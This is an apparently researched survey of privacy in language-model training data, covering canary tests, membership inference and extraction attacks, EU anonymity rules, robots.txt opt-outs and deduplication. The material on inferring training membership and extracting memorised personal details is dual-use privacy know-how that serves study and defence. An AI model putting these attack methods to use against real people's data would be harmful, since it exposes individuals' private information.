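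A planted code can score high even if the model almost never produces it. If the other codes have an average probability of about 0.0001, the planted code can rank first with a probability of 0.0002, which means the model would produce it about once in 5,000 attempts. The score is therefore a more sensitive test of memorization than extraction. The maximum score depends on the number of candidates, so 13 is a perfect score for a four-digit code but not for a ten-digit phone number, whose maximum is 33. A ten-digit number has too many alternatives to check one by one, so testers estimate its rank from a sample.

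Only someone who controls the training can run this test, and the result applies to secrets like the planted canaries. A string of random digits in an otherwise ordinary sentence may be easier or harder to memorise than a real person's medical history. In *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026) made their canaries more realistic by adding invented drug names, such as "Mabsartinib", to synthetic patient records. One group of names was harder to predict even for a model that had not been trained on them, so the team compared the results for each group with that model's results.

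### Membership inference

Membership inference tests whether a particular document was in the training data, without making the model reproduce it. The tester needs the complete document and, for most attacks, the model's token probabilities. The simplest attack uses the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the text. Models tend to predict text better if they have trained on it, so the tester classifies a document as training data if its loss is below some threshold.

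The true-positive rate, also called recall, is the share of members that the test flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags. Moving the threshold changes both. Researchers often summarise the test's performance across all thresholds with the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen member looks more like a member than a randomly chosen non-member does. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

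For privacy, a high true-positive rate matters most when the false-positive rate is very low. If a clinic trained a model on the records of 100 people from a town of 10,000, a test that finds 20% of members at a false-positive rate of 1% would flag 20 patients and 99 other residents, so most of the people flagged would not be patients. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a test that finds 10% of members would flag 10 patients and about 10 others. The second test finds fewer patients, but an attacker could be much more confident in each match. A test's AUC can be close to 0.5 even when it identifies a few people almost with certainty.

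#### Why early results were unreliable

Early attacks on language models mostly used simple signals such as the loss. These work poorly because a model can also predict unseen documents well if they are full of common phrases. Some studies still reported AUCs of about 0.8, but their members (documents used in training) dated from before the model's training cutoff and their non-members were newer, so a test could succeed by detecting newer topics and dates. Maricato repeated an earlier check of one such benchmark, WikiMIA, with a program that used only the words in each document, not the model, and reached an AUC of 0.97. On a benchmark whose members and non-members came from a random split of the Pile, the same kind of program reached only 0.65, and adding information from the model did not improve the result significantly.

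#### Stronger attacks

A stronger attack estimates what a model's loss on a given document would be if the model had trained on it and if it had not. The tester trains many reference models, each on a random half of a large pool of documents, so that about half of the models have trained on any particular document. The tester then checks whether the target model's loss on that document looks more like the losses of the reference models that trained on it or of those that did not. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 models of up to 1 billion parameters to run this attack.

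The attack beat chance, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 for models trained in the usual way, with one pass over the data. The AUC rose to 0.797 for a model trained with ten passes over the same data. Changing only the order of the training data could also flip many of the attack's predictions for individual documents. These results make simpler attacks look unpromising for models of this kind, although the largest models in the study were far smaller than commercial ones.

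Membership inference attacks work better on fine-tuned models. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) introduces an attack with an average AUC of 0.826 across six datasets, compared with 0.754 for the best earlier method. On one dataset, it identified 19.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with the previous best of 9.4%.

Test results are close to chance for personal data that appears once in a huge web dataset. Wei and colleagues obtained AUCs between 0.52 and 0.57 for biographies they inserted once into their largest model's training data, though biographies with many copies were easy to detect. Luo and colleagues tried eight attacks on documents containing email addresses and got AUCs between 0.5 and 0.6.

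How much an attacker learns by confirming that someone's data was in a training set depends on the dataset. An attacker who confirms that Marta's record was used to train a model for one disease learns that she has the disease, but confirming that her résumé was in a crawl of billions of pages tells the attacker almost nothing new about her.

A successful membership test also does not mean that an attacker can extract the document. Of the 1,000 documents that Hayes and colleagues' attack rated most likely to be members, 713 were, compared with about 500 expected from random picks. The easiest of the 713 to extract had about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being extracted per attempt, so an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of seeing it.

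### Facts in other words

A model can reveal that Marta was ill in 2016 without repeating any sentence from her website, and tests that look for the original wording would miss this. *FictionalQA* (2025), which introduces a dataset of invented facts for studying memorisation, reports that models very often learn a fact without memorising any document that contains it. Sander and colleagues (2026), whom Zhao and colleagues cite, found that how much a model can recite does not necessarily predict what someone can extract by asking it questions.

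Wei and colleagues trained one model on identical copies of each biography and another on differently worded versions. For biographies that appeared many times, the model trained on varied versions was better at supplying details from the name alone. A test of exact recall could therefore wrongly rate that model as the safer of the two for someone whose name an attacker knows.

Much of what a model recites from clinical notes is standard wording that reveals nothing about any patient. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) therefore separates patient-specific text from standard wording, and measures whether a model discloses a diagnosis in any words. Question tests and recitation tests can't replace each other, because a model's answers to questions don't show whether it would recite a patient's address when given the start of a note.

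### Why a failed attack does not prove safety

A model may still contain data that an attack failed to extract, because the attack tests only one method within one budget. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in its training data, and used a newer novel by the same author to estimate how well the model predicts unseen text in his style. By that standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of the book, but an attacker with up to 100,000 attempts per passage could reliably extract only 12.3% of it word for word. Some of the remaining passages would take around 10^21 attempts. They propose reserving the term "extractable memorisation" for text that the model has demonstrably memorised and that someone could realistically extract.

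One method may easily extract text that another misses. Furukawa and Oprea tried to extract the home cities of the invented people in their medical dataset from a model, using only each person's name and allowing 50 guesses per person. A standard search for likely answers found the right city 6.9% of the time, while their own search method found it 15.7% of the time on the same model. A developer who tried only the standard search would have underestimated the leak by more than half.

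Reversing a test question can sometimes reveal a leak that the original question missed. Wei and colleagues inserted chat logs with invented usernames into the training data and asked the model to match each username with one of ten personality descriptions. It did little better than chance. When they gave it a description and asked for the username, it chose correctly up to 34% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

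Sample size also limits what a test can show. If a tester tries to extract 3,000 randomly chosen phone numbers and gets none, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1%, by the same reasoning as for a dataset audit that finds no passports. C4 contains an estimated 19.7 million phone numbers, so a model trained on it could still leak almost 20,000 of them. The 0.1% limit applies only to the attack that the tester used.

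### When a model counts as anonymous

The General Data Protection Regulation does not apply to anonymous information, so a developer who can show that a model is anonymous avoids many obligations. In December 2024 the EDPB set out the conditions in Opinion 28/2024, which the Irish regulator had requested. The opinion rejects the view that training always turns personal data into anonymous numbers. Regulators have to judge each model separately, and two likelihoods must both be insignificant:

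- that someone could extract, directly from the model, personal data about the people whose data trained it, including by probabilistic methods;
- that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident.

The assessment has to cover all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, so it can't be limited to ordinary users typing their own names into a chatbot. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can compute the token probabilities and make as many attempts as their resources allow, which can make the model harder to defend as anonymous.

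The opinion names several kinds of attack that developers could test against, including membership inference, attribute inference (deducing an unknown fact about a person), regurgitation of training data, exfiltration (getting data out of the model), model inversion (working backwards from a model's outputs to its training data) and reconstruction of training records. It does not mention canaries by name, though a developer could use them to test for regurgitation. Under the opinion, regulators should also look at how the developer chose and filtered the data, limited memorisation during training and documented these steps, so careful curation counts in a developer's favour but is not enough on its own.

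The opinion doesn't give a number for "insignificant", set a minimum number of attempts or require a control. It says that passing tests against well-known attacks is evidence only of resistance to those attacks. A model that reproduced 16.6% of the details in a test like Maricato's would be hard to call anonymous. A developer could reply that the attacker needed the text before each detail, and a regulator would have to decide whether anyone is reasonably likely to have that text without the detail itself. For the models that Luo and colleagues tested, the dispute would be over whether a correct guess counts as a leak. The opinion refers to personal data from the people in the training set, so a comparison with a model not trained on that data would be useful evidence for either side.

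France's regulator, the CNIL, followed in July 2025 with guidance on deciding whether a model falls under the regulation, which also relies on attacking the model to try to extract data. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that data with the names replaced by codes is not necessarily personal data for every organisation that holds it. Although the case was not about AI, a company that uses someone else's model might cite it to argue that, for that company, the model contains no personal data because the company has no realistic way to extract any. The European Commission's proposed narrower definition of personal data would strengthen that argument, but the member states oppose the proposal and it has not become law. Developers therefore still have to plan for attackers with better tools than their own.

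## Excluding websites and obeying crawler opt-outs

Curators can keep personal data out of a training set at the earliest stage by not collecting the pages that contain it. If a curator excludes Marta's website, her name, phone number, portrait and job history all stay out. The curator has to decide which sites to exclude, but doesn't need a detector to recognise each piece of data.

Curators can exclude websites with a block-list, which names the sites to leave out, or an allow-list, which names the only sites to keep. A block-list lets in personal data from sites that nobody thought to list, while an allow-list excludes harmless pages from sites that nobody has checked.

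Curators can block websites where they know personal data appears. Blocking SlideShare alone would have removed 16% of the résumés that Hong and colleagues matched to real people in CommonPool. Blocking the Bing and Pinterest image servers would have removed another 64%, but also every harmless picture stored there. Alternatively, curators can follow site owners' wishes, usually expressed in a robots.txt file.

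### How robots.txt works

A robots.txt file is a short text file at the top level of a website that lists which crawlers may fetch which pages. Websites have used such files since 1994, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, formally standardised them in 2022. Marta's file might look like this:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /blog/

User-agent: *
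Disallow: /cv/
```

"User-agent" is the name a crawler identifies itself by, and GPTBot is the crawler that OpenAI uses to collect training data. The asterisk covers every crawler that the file does not name elsewhere. Under the standard, a crawler follows the group of rules that names it and ignores the general group. GPTBot can therefore still fetch Marta's résumé at /cv/, though she may think she has kept all crawlers away from it. To block GPTBot as well, she would have to repeat the /cv/ line under GPTBot.

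A site owner also has to know which names to list in robots.txt. OpenAI uses GPTBot for training, OAI-SearchBot for search and ChatGPT-User to fetch pages that a user asks about. Common Crawl's crawler is CCBot. Google-Extended is a name, not a crawler, that owners can use to limit what Google's generative models do with their pages without affecting Google's search crawler. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, read the robots.txt files of 569 startup websites in October 2026 and found that 467 did not name any AI crawler. Only 18 blocked a training crawler, and 15 of those did not block AI search crawlers. Startups want people to find them, so other kinds of site may well block AI crawlers more often.

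The file's rules work only if a crawler's operator has programmed it to follow them, because the web server sends the page to any program that requests it. According to the IETF standard, the rules "are not a form of access authorization". To block a crawler, a website's owner needs a login page, a firewall or a company such as Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites and can block crawlers it recognises.

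### Newer signals

A robots.txt rule controls which pages a crawler may fetch, not what its operator does with them afterwards. With Cloudflare's Content Signals, introduced in 2025, site owners can add a line such as "Content-Signal: ai-train=no" to allow fetching but object to training. The TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) lets them state a similar objection in a separate file, in the server's response or in the page's code. Some owners use "noai" tags or files named ai.txt and llms.txt. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a protocol for consent and payment, argues that files of this kind are declarations with no means of enforcement.

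Few website owners have adopted the alternatives. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) surveyed 3.4 million websites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026. In every country, Content Signals and robots.txt rules against named crawlers together made up more than 93% of opt-outs, and TDMRep made up less than 2%.

The IETF set up a working group in 2025 to agree on a common vocabulary for stating preferences about AI use of content. According to Lawenda, there was still no harmonised standard for opting out in late 2026. The lack of a standard matters most in the EU. Copyright law there lets AI developers copy lawfully accessible works for data mining unless the rightholder has reserved that use, and the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to respect such reservations. The European Commission opened a consultation in December 2025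 on which protocols should count as valid reservations, but had not published a list by October 2026. Courts disagree on whether a sentence in ordinary language is enough to reserve the right, and a German case on this question was still undecided in October 2026.

### CommonPool's download tool

A website can also attach a preference to a single image by adding an X-Robots-Tag header to the response that delivers the file. A crawler can read robots.txt first and skip the whole site, but it receives an X-Robots-Tag only after requesting the image, and the owner has to attach the tag to every image.

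CommonPool's download tool obeys the tag unless the user turns this off, but it does not check robots.txt. One of the tool's developers told Hong and colleagues that checking was impractical. Anyone who downloaded the dataset in 2025 could therefore still have collected images from a site whose owner had blocked every AI crawler in robots.txt in 2024. Common Crawl's compliance with robots.txt does little to prevent this, because CommonPool's links come from snapshots taken before most owners added rules about AI.

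When Hong and colleagues downloaded their sample in April 2025, 2.7 million links (21.4%) failed, although the curators had fetched all of those images in 2023. Dead links caused 35.4% of the failures, and another 19.0% were refusals, in which the server denied the program permission. Refusals therefore affected about 4% of all links in the sample, which would be about 520 million in the full dataset. Some of the refused images loaded normally when the researchers opened them by hand, so the servers had probably recognised the download script as a crawler. A further 51,000 links failed because of an X-Robots-Tag.

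Hong and colleagues interpret the refusals as an explicit rejection of consent. Some servers may refuse automated downloads to save bandwidth, so the figure doesn't measure how many owners objected to AI training. Whatever the reason, a refusal prevents only later downloads of the image itself.

### Applying today's opt-outs to old crawls

Common Crawl obeys robots.txt at the time it fetches a page, so a block that a site owner adds in 2024 does not stop developers from training on copies from earlier years. The Swiss team behind Apertus, a family of open language models, solves this problem by applying recent opt-outs to old crawls. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team did this for the first version.

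They selected the million English sites and the million sites in other languages that contributed the most text to two large datasets made from Common Crawl. They then downloaded each site's robots.txt file from January 2025, checked it for rules blocking a list of AI crawlers, and deleted the blocked content from every crawl between 2013 and 2024. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the multilingual ones.

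The team treated a missing robots.txt file as permission. The filter can therefore delete old copies of Marta's résumé if she keeps her site online and blocks AI crawlers, but the copies stay in the training data if she takes the whole site down. The team also checked the files of only the top million sites by volume of text, and a site with one résumé on it probably would not be among them.

Apertus 1.5, released in October 2026, can also process images and audio. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, applied the same filter to image datasets that record the page each picture appeared on. One of these is MINT-1T, a collection of web documents with their images. The team's usual rule, which excludes sites known to have opted out, removes about 2% of MINT-1T. A strict allow-list, keeping only sites in the team's existing database of robots.txt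 files, would have removed about 96%.

Almost all of the gap comes from sites whose preferences the team had not recorded. The 96% figure therefore reflects the coverage of a database built for text, and most of those sites' owners may have no objection. But the amount of data left depends heavily on how a developer treats silence. The EDPB does not count silence as consent, yet a developer who required recorded permission for every site would have lost nearly the whole dataset.

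Many image datasets keep only the address of the server that stores the picture. Marta's portrait might appear on her own site while the file sits on a hosting company's server. A curator then cannot tell that the picture belongs to her page, and the hosting company, rather than Marta, sets the rules in that server's robots.txt file. Xu and colleagues report that they cannot filter such datasets by opt-out. CommonPool's table also omits the page's address, so even a download tool that checked robots.txt would often read the wrong site's file.

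### How many sites opt out

The share of sites that opt out depends heavily on which sites researchers count. The first three rows below are Lawenda's results. The others come from earlier work by Longpre and colleagues (2024) on AI training datasets and Fletcher (2024) on news, both cited by Lawenda.

| Sites | Share restricting AI crawlers or training |
|---|---|
| German sites recorded by Common Crawl, 2026 | 0.70% |
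| Czech sites recorded by Common Crawl, 2026 | 3.82% |
| Random sample of registered Slovak sites, 2026 | 4.30% |
| Random sample of sites in three training datasets | 3.4% |
| The 2,000 sites with the most text in those datasets | 26.5% |
| Top news sites in ten countries, blocking OpenAI, end of 2023 | 48% |

Large, professionally run sites opt out far more often than small ones, which helps explain why Apertus lost 8% of its English text even though only a few percent of ordinary sites opt out. According to *terms.txt*, these restrictions barely existed in April 2023, but a year later they covered more than 5% of the tokens in major training datasets.

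Many opt-outs do not reflect a decision by the site's owner. Shoptet, a company that hosts online shops, seems to have added "ai-train=no" to its customers' files by default in August or September 2026. That default accounts for 78% of Czech opt-outs and 70% of Slovak ones. Lawenda found that default opt-outs reach 60% to 95% of a platform's sites, while those that owners must switch on reach at most 2.1%. On Squarespace, a popular tool for building personal websites, only 0.19% of live sites use the opt-out setting. If Marta built her site there, she is probably not opted out, but Squarespace could opt out most of its customers by changing the default.

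### Whether crawlers comply

Researchers test compliance by publishing a robots.txt file and checking the server's logs for crawlers that ignore it. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) monitored two websites for six months, one that disallowed all crawlers with a general rule and one that listed each AI crawler by name. Seven AI crawlers visited. Six obeyed robots.txt, as their operators had promised. ByteDance had made no such promise for the seventh, Bytespider, which ignored the file.

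Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) found weaker compliance in a larger study, *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*. They analysed 40 days of traffic to 36 websites run by their institution, including visits from 130 bots that identified themselves. On one busy site they posted three increasingly strict versions of robots.txt, each for two weeks. Compliance fell as the rules became stricter. AI assistants and crawlers that collect data for AI complied more than search engine crawlers but less than search-optimisation companies' bots. AI search crawlers rarely checked the file.

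*Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), a study of robots.txt on news and misinformation sites, summarises this evidence as moderate compliance by AI bots overall and good compliance by the major AI crawlers. These findings are compatible because companies with well-known crawlers have reputations to protect, unlike anonymous scrapers. Kim and colleagues also found that some apparent violations came from programs using another bot's name. Published compliance rates exclude bots that pose as ordinary browsers, so they probably overstate how well crawlers as a whole comply.

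Lawenda's Slovak data offer indirect evidence that Common Crawl's CCBot, the most important crawler for open datasets, obeys robots.txt. Only 0.35% of the sampled sites in Common Crawl's index block CCBot, compared with 2.75% of those outside it. If CCBot does obey the file, an owner who blocks it in time can stay out of every dataset built from its later crawls. But a developer can comply fully when crawling and still train on an old archive copy, which no test of crawler behaviour would detect.

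### What compliance costs

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) measured how obeying opt-outs affects model performance by training pairs of models that differed only in their data. One model trained on FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of educational web pages. The other trained on the same dataset without sites that had opted out by January 2025, whose removal made the dataset 8% smaller. Each model had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens.

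The model trained on all the data averaged 42.5% on ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, and the compliant model averaged 42.8%. The two differed by more than five points on one test, so the 0.3-point gap between the averages could easily be chance. When Fan and colleagues also removed 1,158 news publishers, which cut another 4% of the tokens, the average was 42.6%. They attribute the small effect to republished articles and to other sources that contain the same facts.

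Medicine was the exception. The researchers continued training a compliant model, already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens, with and without medical sites that had opted out. Including those sites raised the score on a test of biomedical research questions from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on a test of health and science claims from 44.5% to 46.9%. With a much shorter training run, the first gain disappeared and the second shrank to 0.6 points.

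These models are very small by 2026 standards, and Fan and colleagues do not establish whether the performance loss grows with model size. Apertus shows that a developer can train a 70-billion-parameter model on filtered data, but its team did not report a matching model trained on unfiltered data, which would show how much filtering reduced performance. The loss could also grow as more website owners opt out.

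### Opt-outs as a privacy measure

The person who runs a website decides whether to opt out of crawling, and this is often not the person described there. If Marta appears on her former employer's staff page, the employer decides whether crawlers may copy it. Under EU copyright law, the right to object belongs to whoever holds the rights in the page, so Marta would have to rely on a removal request instead.

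Owners also tend to opt out for reasons unrelated to privacy. Among the 20 sites that lost the most documents in Fan and colleagues' filtering, most covered news, science and technology, or health information, and their publishers have content to sell. Personal blogs, where people write about themselves, their families and their illnesses, made up a larger share of the dataset after filtering because the filter removed other pages at a higher rate.

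People with small sites may have a reason not to opt out. *terms.txt* reports that Cloudflare describes their choice as one between allowing AI training and becoming harder to find. Marta published her résumé so that employers would see it. Where search and training crawlers have separate names, she could block only the training crawlers, but she would have to know about the separate names, and some companies use one crawler for both.

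A more basic problem is that excluding a site doesn't remove copies of its content from other sites. Fan and colleagues searched their dataset for documents that shared a run of 50 words or word pieces with a *New York Times* article. Such documents made up 0.354% of the dataset before filtering and 0.267% afterwards, a fall of only about a quarter, even though the filtering had removed the newspaper's own site. Many of the remaining matches were republished articles. Personal details may spread less widely than news, but some of the résumés in CommonPool had spread to several image hosts. Excluding Marta's site would not remove a copy of her details from a recruitment site that allows crawlers.

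Some evidence suggests that excluding a source makes a model reveal less of it. Fan and colleagues gave both models the openings of 12,800 *New York Times* articles and compared the continuations with the originals. The longest matching passage was on average 8% shorter for the compliant model, which also did slightly worse on factual questions about the articles, answering 27.5% correctly rather than 28.9%. Any fluent model will match some common phrases by chance, so the drop in real memorisation was probably larger than 8%. The experiment tested only news articles, and the effect may differ for personal data such as phone numbers. The finished Apertus models don't isolate the effect of exclusion, because their developers also masked some identifiers and used a training method that suppresses memorisation.

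Defenders of exclusion can reply that no single method has to catch everything, and that this one takes little computation and is easy to check. A curator only has to match each document's address against a list of sites, rather than run a detector over billions of pages. If the dataset is public and keeps those addresses, an outsider can compare them with the robots.txt files and find any site the curator should have removed, which is a more direct check than anyone can make of a detector's recall.

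Exclusion also removes details that detectors handle badly. Even a good detector may miss one of Marta's direct identifiers, and it would probably leave her quasi-identifiers in place. Excluding the page removes them all. This is a strong argument for starting with exclusion, especially on sites that consist mostly of personal profiles. But the benefit is limited to pages that the curator excludes, and most of the small sites in Lawenda's survey had not asked to be excluded.

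## Removing duplicates

Copies of Marta's résumé on other sites can stay in the training data even after a curator excludes her own site. Deduplication aims to reduce these copies to one, without needing to identify the personal data in them. Curators use it mainly to save computing time and improve their models, but it also makes a model less likely to memorise whatever was repeated.

### Why personal data repeats

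A single document usually changes a model's weights only slightly, and training on other documents can partly reverse the change. If the same phone number follows Marta's name in 100 documents, the changes add up, and learning the number improves the model's predictions on 100 documents instead of one.

Personal details repeat for ordinary reasons. An email signature appears under every message its owner sends to a public mailing list, a company may print a contact's phone number at the foot of every web page, and people repost documents. *Finding Similar Items*, a textbook chapter on detecting similar documents, describes two other sources of repetition. Mirror sites copy a whole website to another server, and newspapers run the same news agency article, each trimming it and adding its own logo and advertisements. An agency report that names a defendant could therefore appear on hundreds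 of sites in slightly different forms.

Crawlers also create copies by visiting the same page repeatedly. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a dataset made from many Common Crawl snapshots, in which deduplication removed more than 80% of the pages collected around 2020. When two pages matched, the curators kept the newer one. This can help protect privacy when someone deletes a phone number from an otherwise unchanged résumé, because deduplication discards the older version.

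### Matching long passages

*DataComp-LM* (2024), a study of how to select web text for training, points out that "duplicate" can mean an identical document, a document that differs only in its header or footer, or a mostly original document that shares a long passage with others. Identical documents are easy to find. A program computes a hash, a short number derived from the text, for each document and deletes any whose hash it has already seen. But changing a single character changes the hash, so curators need other methods to find the other two kinds.

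*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) uses a suffix array to find passages that documents share. The program joins the whole dataset into one sequence and alphabetically sorts all its suffixes, where a suffix is the text from any position to the end. The suffixes of "banana", in order, are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". Suffixes that start with the same text end up side by side, as "ana" and "anana" do, so the program can find every repeated passage by comparing neighbours in a single pass. When two documents share at least 50 tokens in a row, it cuts the passage from one of them.

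The 50-token minimum stops the program from deleting common phrases, but most contact details are also shorter than 50 tokens. An email signature with Marta's name, job title, phone number and address might take 30 tokens, so it could appear under thousands of different messages without the program removing any copy. Lee and colleagues ran into this limit with a dataset of single news sentences, where 90% of the documents had fewer than 50 tokens, so the program could not match them even if they were identical.

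### Finding near-duplicates with MinHash

Comparing every document with every other takes too long. Leskovec (2025) calculates in *CS246*, a Stanford course on large datasets, that a computer making a million comparisons a second would need five days for a million documents and more than a year for ten million. For the billions of documents in a modern training set, the same computer would need millions of years. MinHash picks out the few pairs worth comparing.

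The program first breaks each document into overlapping runs of words, called shingles. The Jaccard similarity of two documents, J, is the number of distinct shingles they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Suppose Marta's résumé has 400 words and therefore 396 five-word shingles. If a recruitment site adds 100 words above it, the copy has 496 shingles, so J is 396/496, or about 0.8. If the site adds 600 words, J falls to about 0.4.

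Next, the program puts all possible shingles in a random order and records which of a document's shingles comes first. The recorded shingle is the same for two documents with probability J, because each shingle found in either document is equally likely to come first, and the records match only if that first shingle is in both. Repeating this with 100 random orders gives each document a signature of 100 values.

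The program divides the signature into b bands of r values each and compares two documents only if they agree on every value in at least one band. They agree on a whole band with probability J^r, so they fail to agree on any of the b bands with probability (1 − J^r)^b. The chance that the program compares them is therefore

1 − (1 − J^r)^b

With r = 5 and b = 20, a pair with J = 0.8 agrees on any given band with probability 0.328. The probability that it agrees on none of the 20 bands is about 0.00035, so the program compares 99.96% of such pairs. It compares 19% of pairs with J = 0.4.

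Curators choose different values. Lee and colleagues used 450 bands of 20, and *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a web dataset in many languages, used 14 bands of 8. The formula gives these chances of comparison:

| Similarity (J) | 20 bands of 5 | 14 bands of 8 | 450 bands of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 19% | 0.9% | under 0.01% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 21% | 1.6% |
| 0.7 | 97.5% | 56% | 30% |
| 0.8 | 99.96% | 92% | 99.5% |

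Many programs then check the selected pairs more exactly. Lee and colleagues treated two documents as duplicates only if they were more than 80% alike in a word-by-word comparison. The recruitment page contains Marta's whole résumé, but its 600 extra words would make it fail that check. Substring matching would catch it. A résumé with one word changed every few lines may never share 50 tokens in a row with the original, so substring matching could miss it, but MinHash would probably match the two.

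### The first experiments

Lee and colleagues applied both methods to datasets that had already gone through simpler deduplication. MinHash identified 3% of the documents in C4 and 14% of those in RealNews, a collection of news articles, as near-duplicates. Repeated passages made up 7% of the tokens in C4 and 19% in RealNews. One 61-word sentence about wedding decorations appeared 61,036 times in C4.

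They then trained three models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on the original C4, C4 after MinHash and C4 after substring matching, respectively. Each model generated 100,000 texts without a prompt. After one pass over the data, 1.93% of the first model's tokens belonged to passages of at least 50 tokens copied from its training data. The figure was 0.19% for the MinHash model and 0.14% for the substring model, both at least 90% lower.

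Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, generated text from several models and counted how often it contained each 100-character sequence from the training data. A sequence that appeared ten times in the data was generated about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once, far more than the ten times expected if output were proportional to the number of copies. Deleting nine of ten copies should therefore reduce leakage by much more than 90%.

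In a direct test of deduplication, Lee and colleagues' original model and their substring model, which was trained after repeated passages were removed, each generated a million texts. The original model reproduced 1,427,212 different 400-character sequences from its training data, and the substring model reproduced 68,090, about 21 times fewer.

Neither experiment counted personal data separately. Lee and colleagues noticed that much of the memorised text was fairly harmless, but they did not study this systematically. The 21-fold drop also applies to passages of 400 characters, so it is little evidence of what happens to a phone number in a short email signature, which the 50-token rule would have left in every message.

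### Planting copies at random

Text that appears often on the web may also be easier to memorise for other reasons, such as simple wording. To separate these effects, Wei and colleagues trained their Hubble models on data in which each invented biography or other test passage appeared a randomly assigned number of times, from 0 to 256. They first deleted 7,540 web documents that matched the planted text. On the largest model, the best membership inference attack on the biographies had an AUC of 0.57 for one copy, 0.69 for four, 0.90 for 16 and 1.0 for 64. Because the number of copies was assigned at random, it must have caused the increase.

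Dataset size also affects memorisation. Wei and colleagues planted the same text in datasets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. With the same number of copies, the models trained on the larger dataset memorised less on nearly every test. They recommend this "dilution" as a complement to deduplication. But the experiment held the number of copies fixed, whereas a developer who collects five times as much web text will probably collect more copies of the same pages. Increasing model size also counteracts dilution, since the 8-billion-parameter models memorised text from fewer copies than the 1-billion-parameter ones.

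Wei and colleagues also varied when a model saw the planted text. The finished model showed no memorisation of the text in their tests if it appeared only in the first quarter of training. When the text appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorised more than when the copies were spread throughout. They therefore advise developers to put sensitive data early in training. Developers need to know which documents are sensitive to do this, and could then usually delete them instead, so the advice is most useful for data they have a reason to keep, such as medical records for a medical model.

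### Copies with small changes

Removing exact copies helps less if models also learn from copies that differ slightly. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) fine-tuned a model on invented 100-token passages, each in ten versions. When the ten versions were identical, a membership inference attack reached an AUC of 0.90. When four tokens were changed in every version but the original, it still reached 0.87, compared with 0.59 for a single copy. If the four changes were evenly spaced, no two versions would share 50 tokens in a row, so a program that looks for matching 50-token substrings would miss them all.

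In a larger study, *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) planted altered copies in the training data of four models with roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters. They measured the AUC and calculated how many exact copies would give the same value.

| Change to each 100-token copy | Worth, in exact copies |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted after every 20 | 0.83 |
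| 10 tokens replaced | 0.60–0.65 |
| 50 tokens replaced | 0.13–0.19 |
| Paraphrased by a language model | 0.13–0.34 |

By this measure, ten versions of Marta's résumé with a tenth of the tokens changed would count for about as much as six exact copies. Paraphrases counted for less, depending on how much of the original wording they kept. However, the study measured how well models memorized wording. Wei and colleagues' models could still learn the facts in a biography from differently worded versions.

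Altered copies are common in real data. Shilov and colleagues searched SlimPajama, a dataset of 627 billion tokens whose curators had already removed near-duplicate documents. They picked 100 passages that each appeared about 1,000 times word for word, scanned 5% of the dataset and scaled up the results. On average, each passage had about 4,000 further copies within 14 edits and more than 20,000 within 50. Removing exact matches of at least 50 tokens would have left about 2,500 altered copies per passage within 20 edits. Shilov and colleagues estimate that each copy this similar counts for more than 0.3 of an exact copy.

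These counts are not typical of a person's data. The researchers chose heavily repeated passages and do not expect a random passage to have many altered copies. One of their examples is a set of Wikipedia articles about French towns that follow the same template. Personal data can follow templates too, as in staff directories and court listings, but a model mostly learns the template when a thousand people's entries share it. The risk to Marta comes from altered copies that all contain her details.

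In 2024, Shilov and colleagues examined repeated sequences in the Pile and found that nearly 30% had at least one copy that differed by one to four tokens. If the same is true of the datasets in Kandpal and colleagues' earlier experiments, some of the effect they attributed to ten exact copies came from altered copies that they did not count.

### Deduplication and model quality

Moderate deduplication does little harm to a model's performance and often improves it. Lee and colleagues found that models trained on deduplicated datasets, which were up to 19% smaller, predicted new text at least as well as a model trained on the original data. Substring matching seems to matter most. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports that models trained on data deduplicated with MinHash alone did worse on standard tasks than models trained on data deduplicated with substring matching, and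 that using both methods brought no significant further gain. The curators still ran MinHash first because it requires less computation and reduces the amount of data that substring matching has to process.

Removing more duplicates can make a model worse. The curators of FineWeb, a large English dataset, removed near-duplicates within each Common Crawl snapshot but not between snapshots, which left 20 trillion tokens. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that they then tried keeping only one document per web address, which cut the dataset to 5.6 trillion tokens and produced a worse model. Three methods that removed repeated lines also produced worse models, so the curators kept the duplicates between snapshots.

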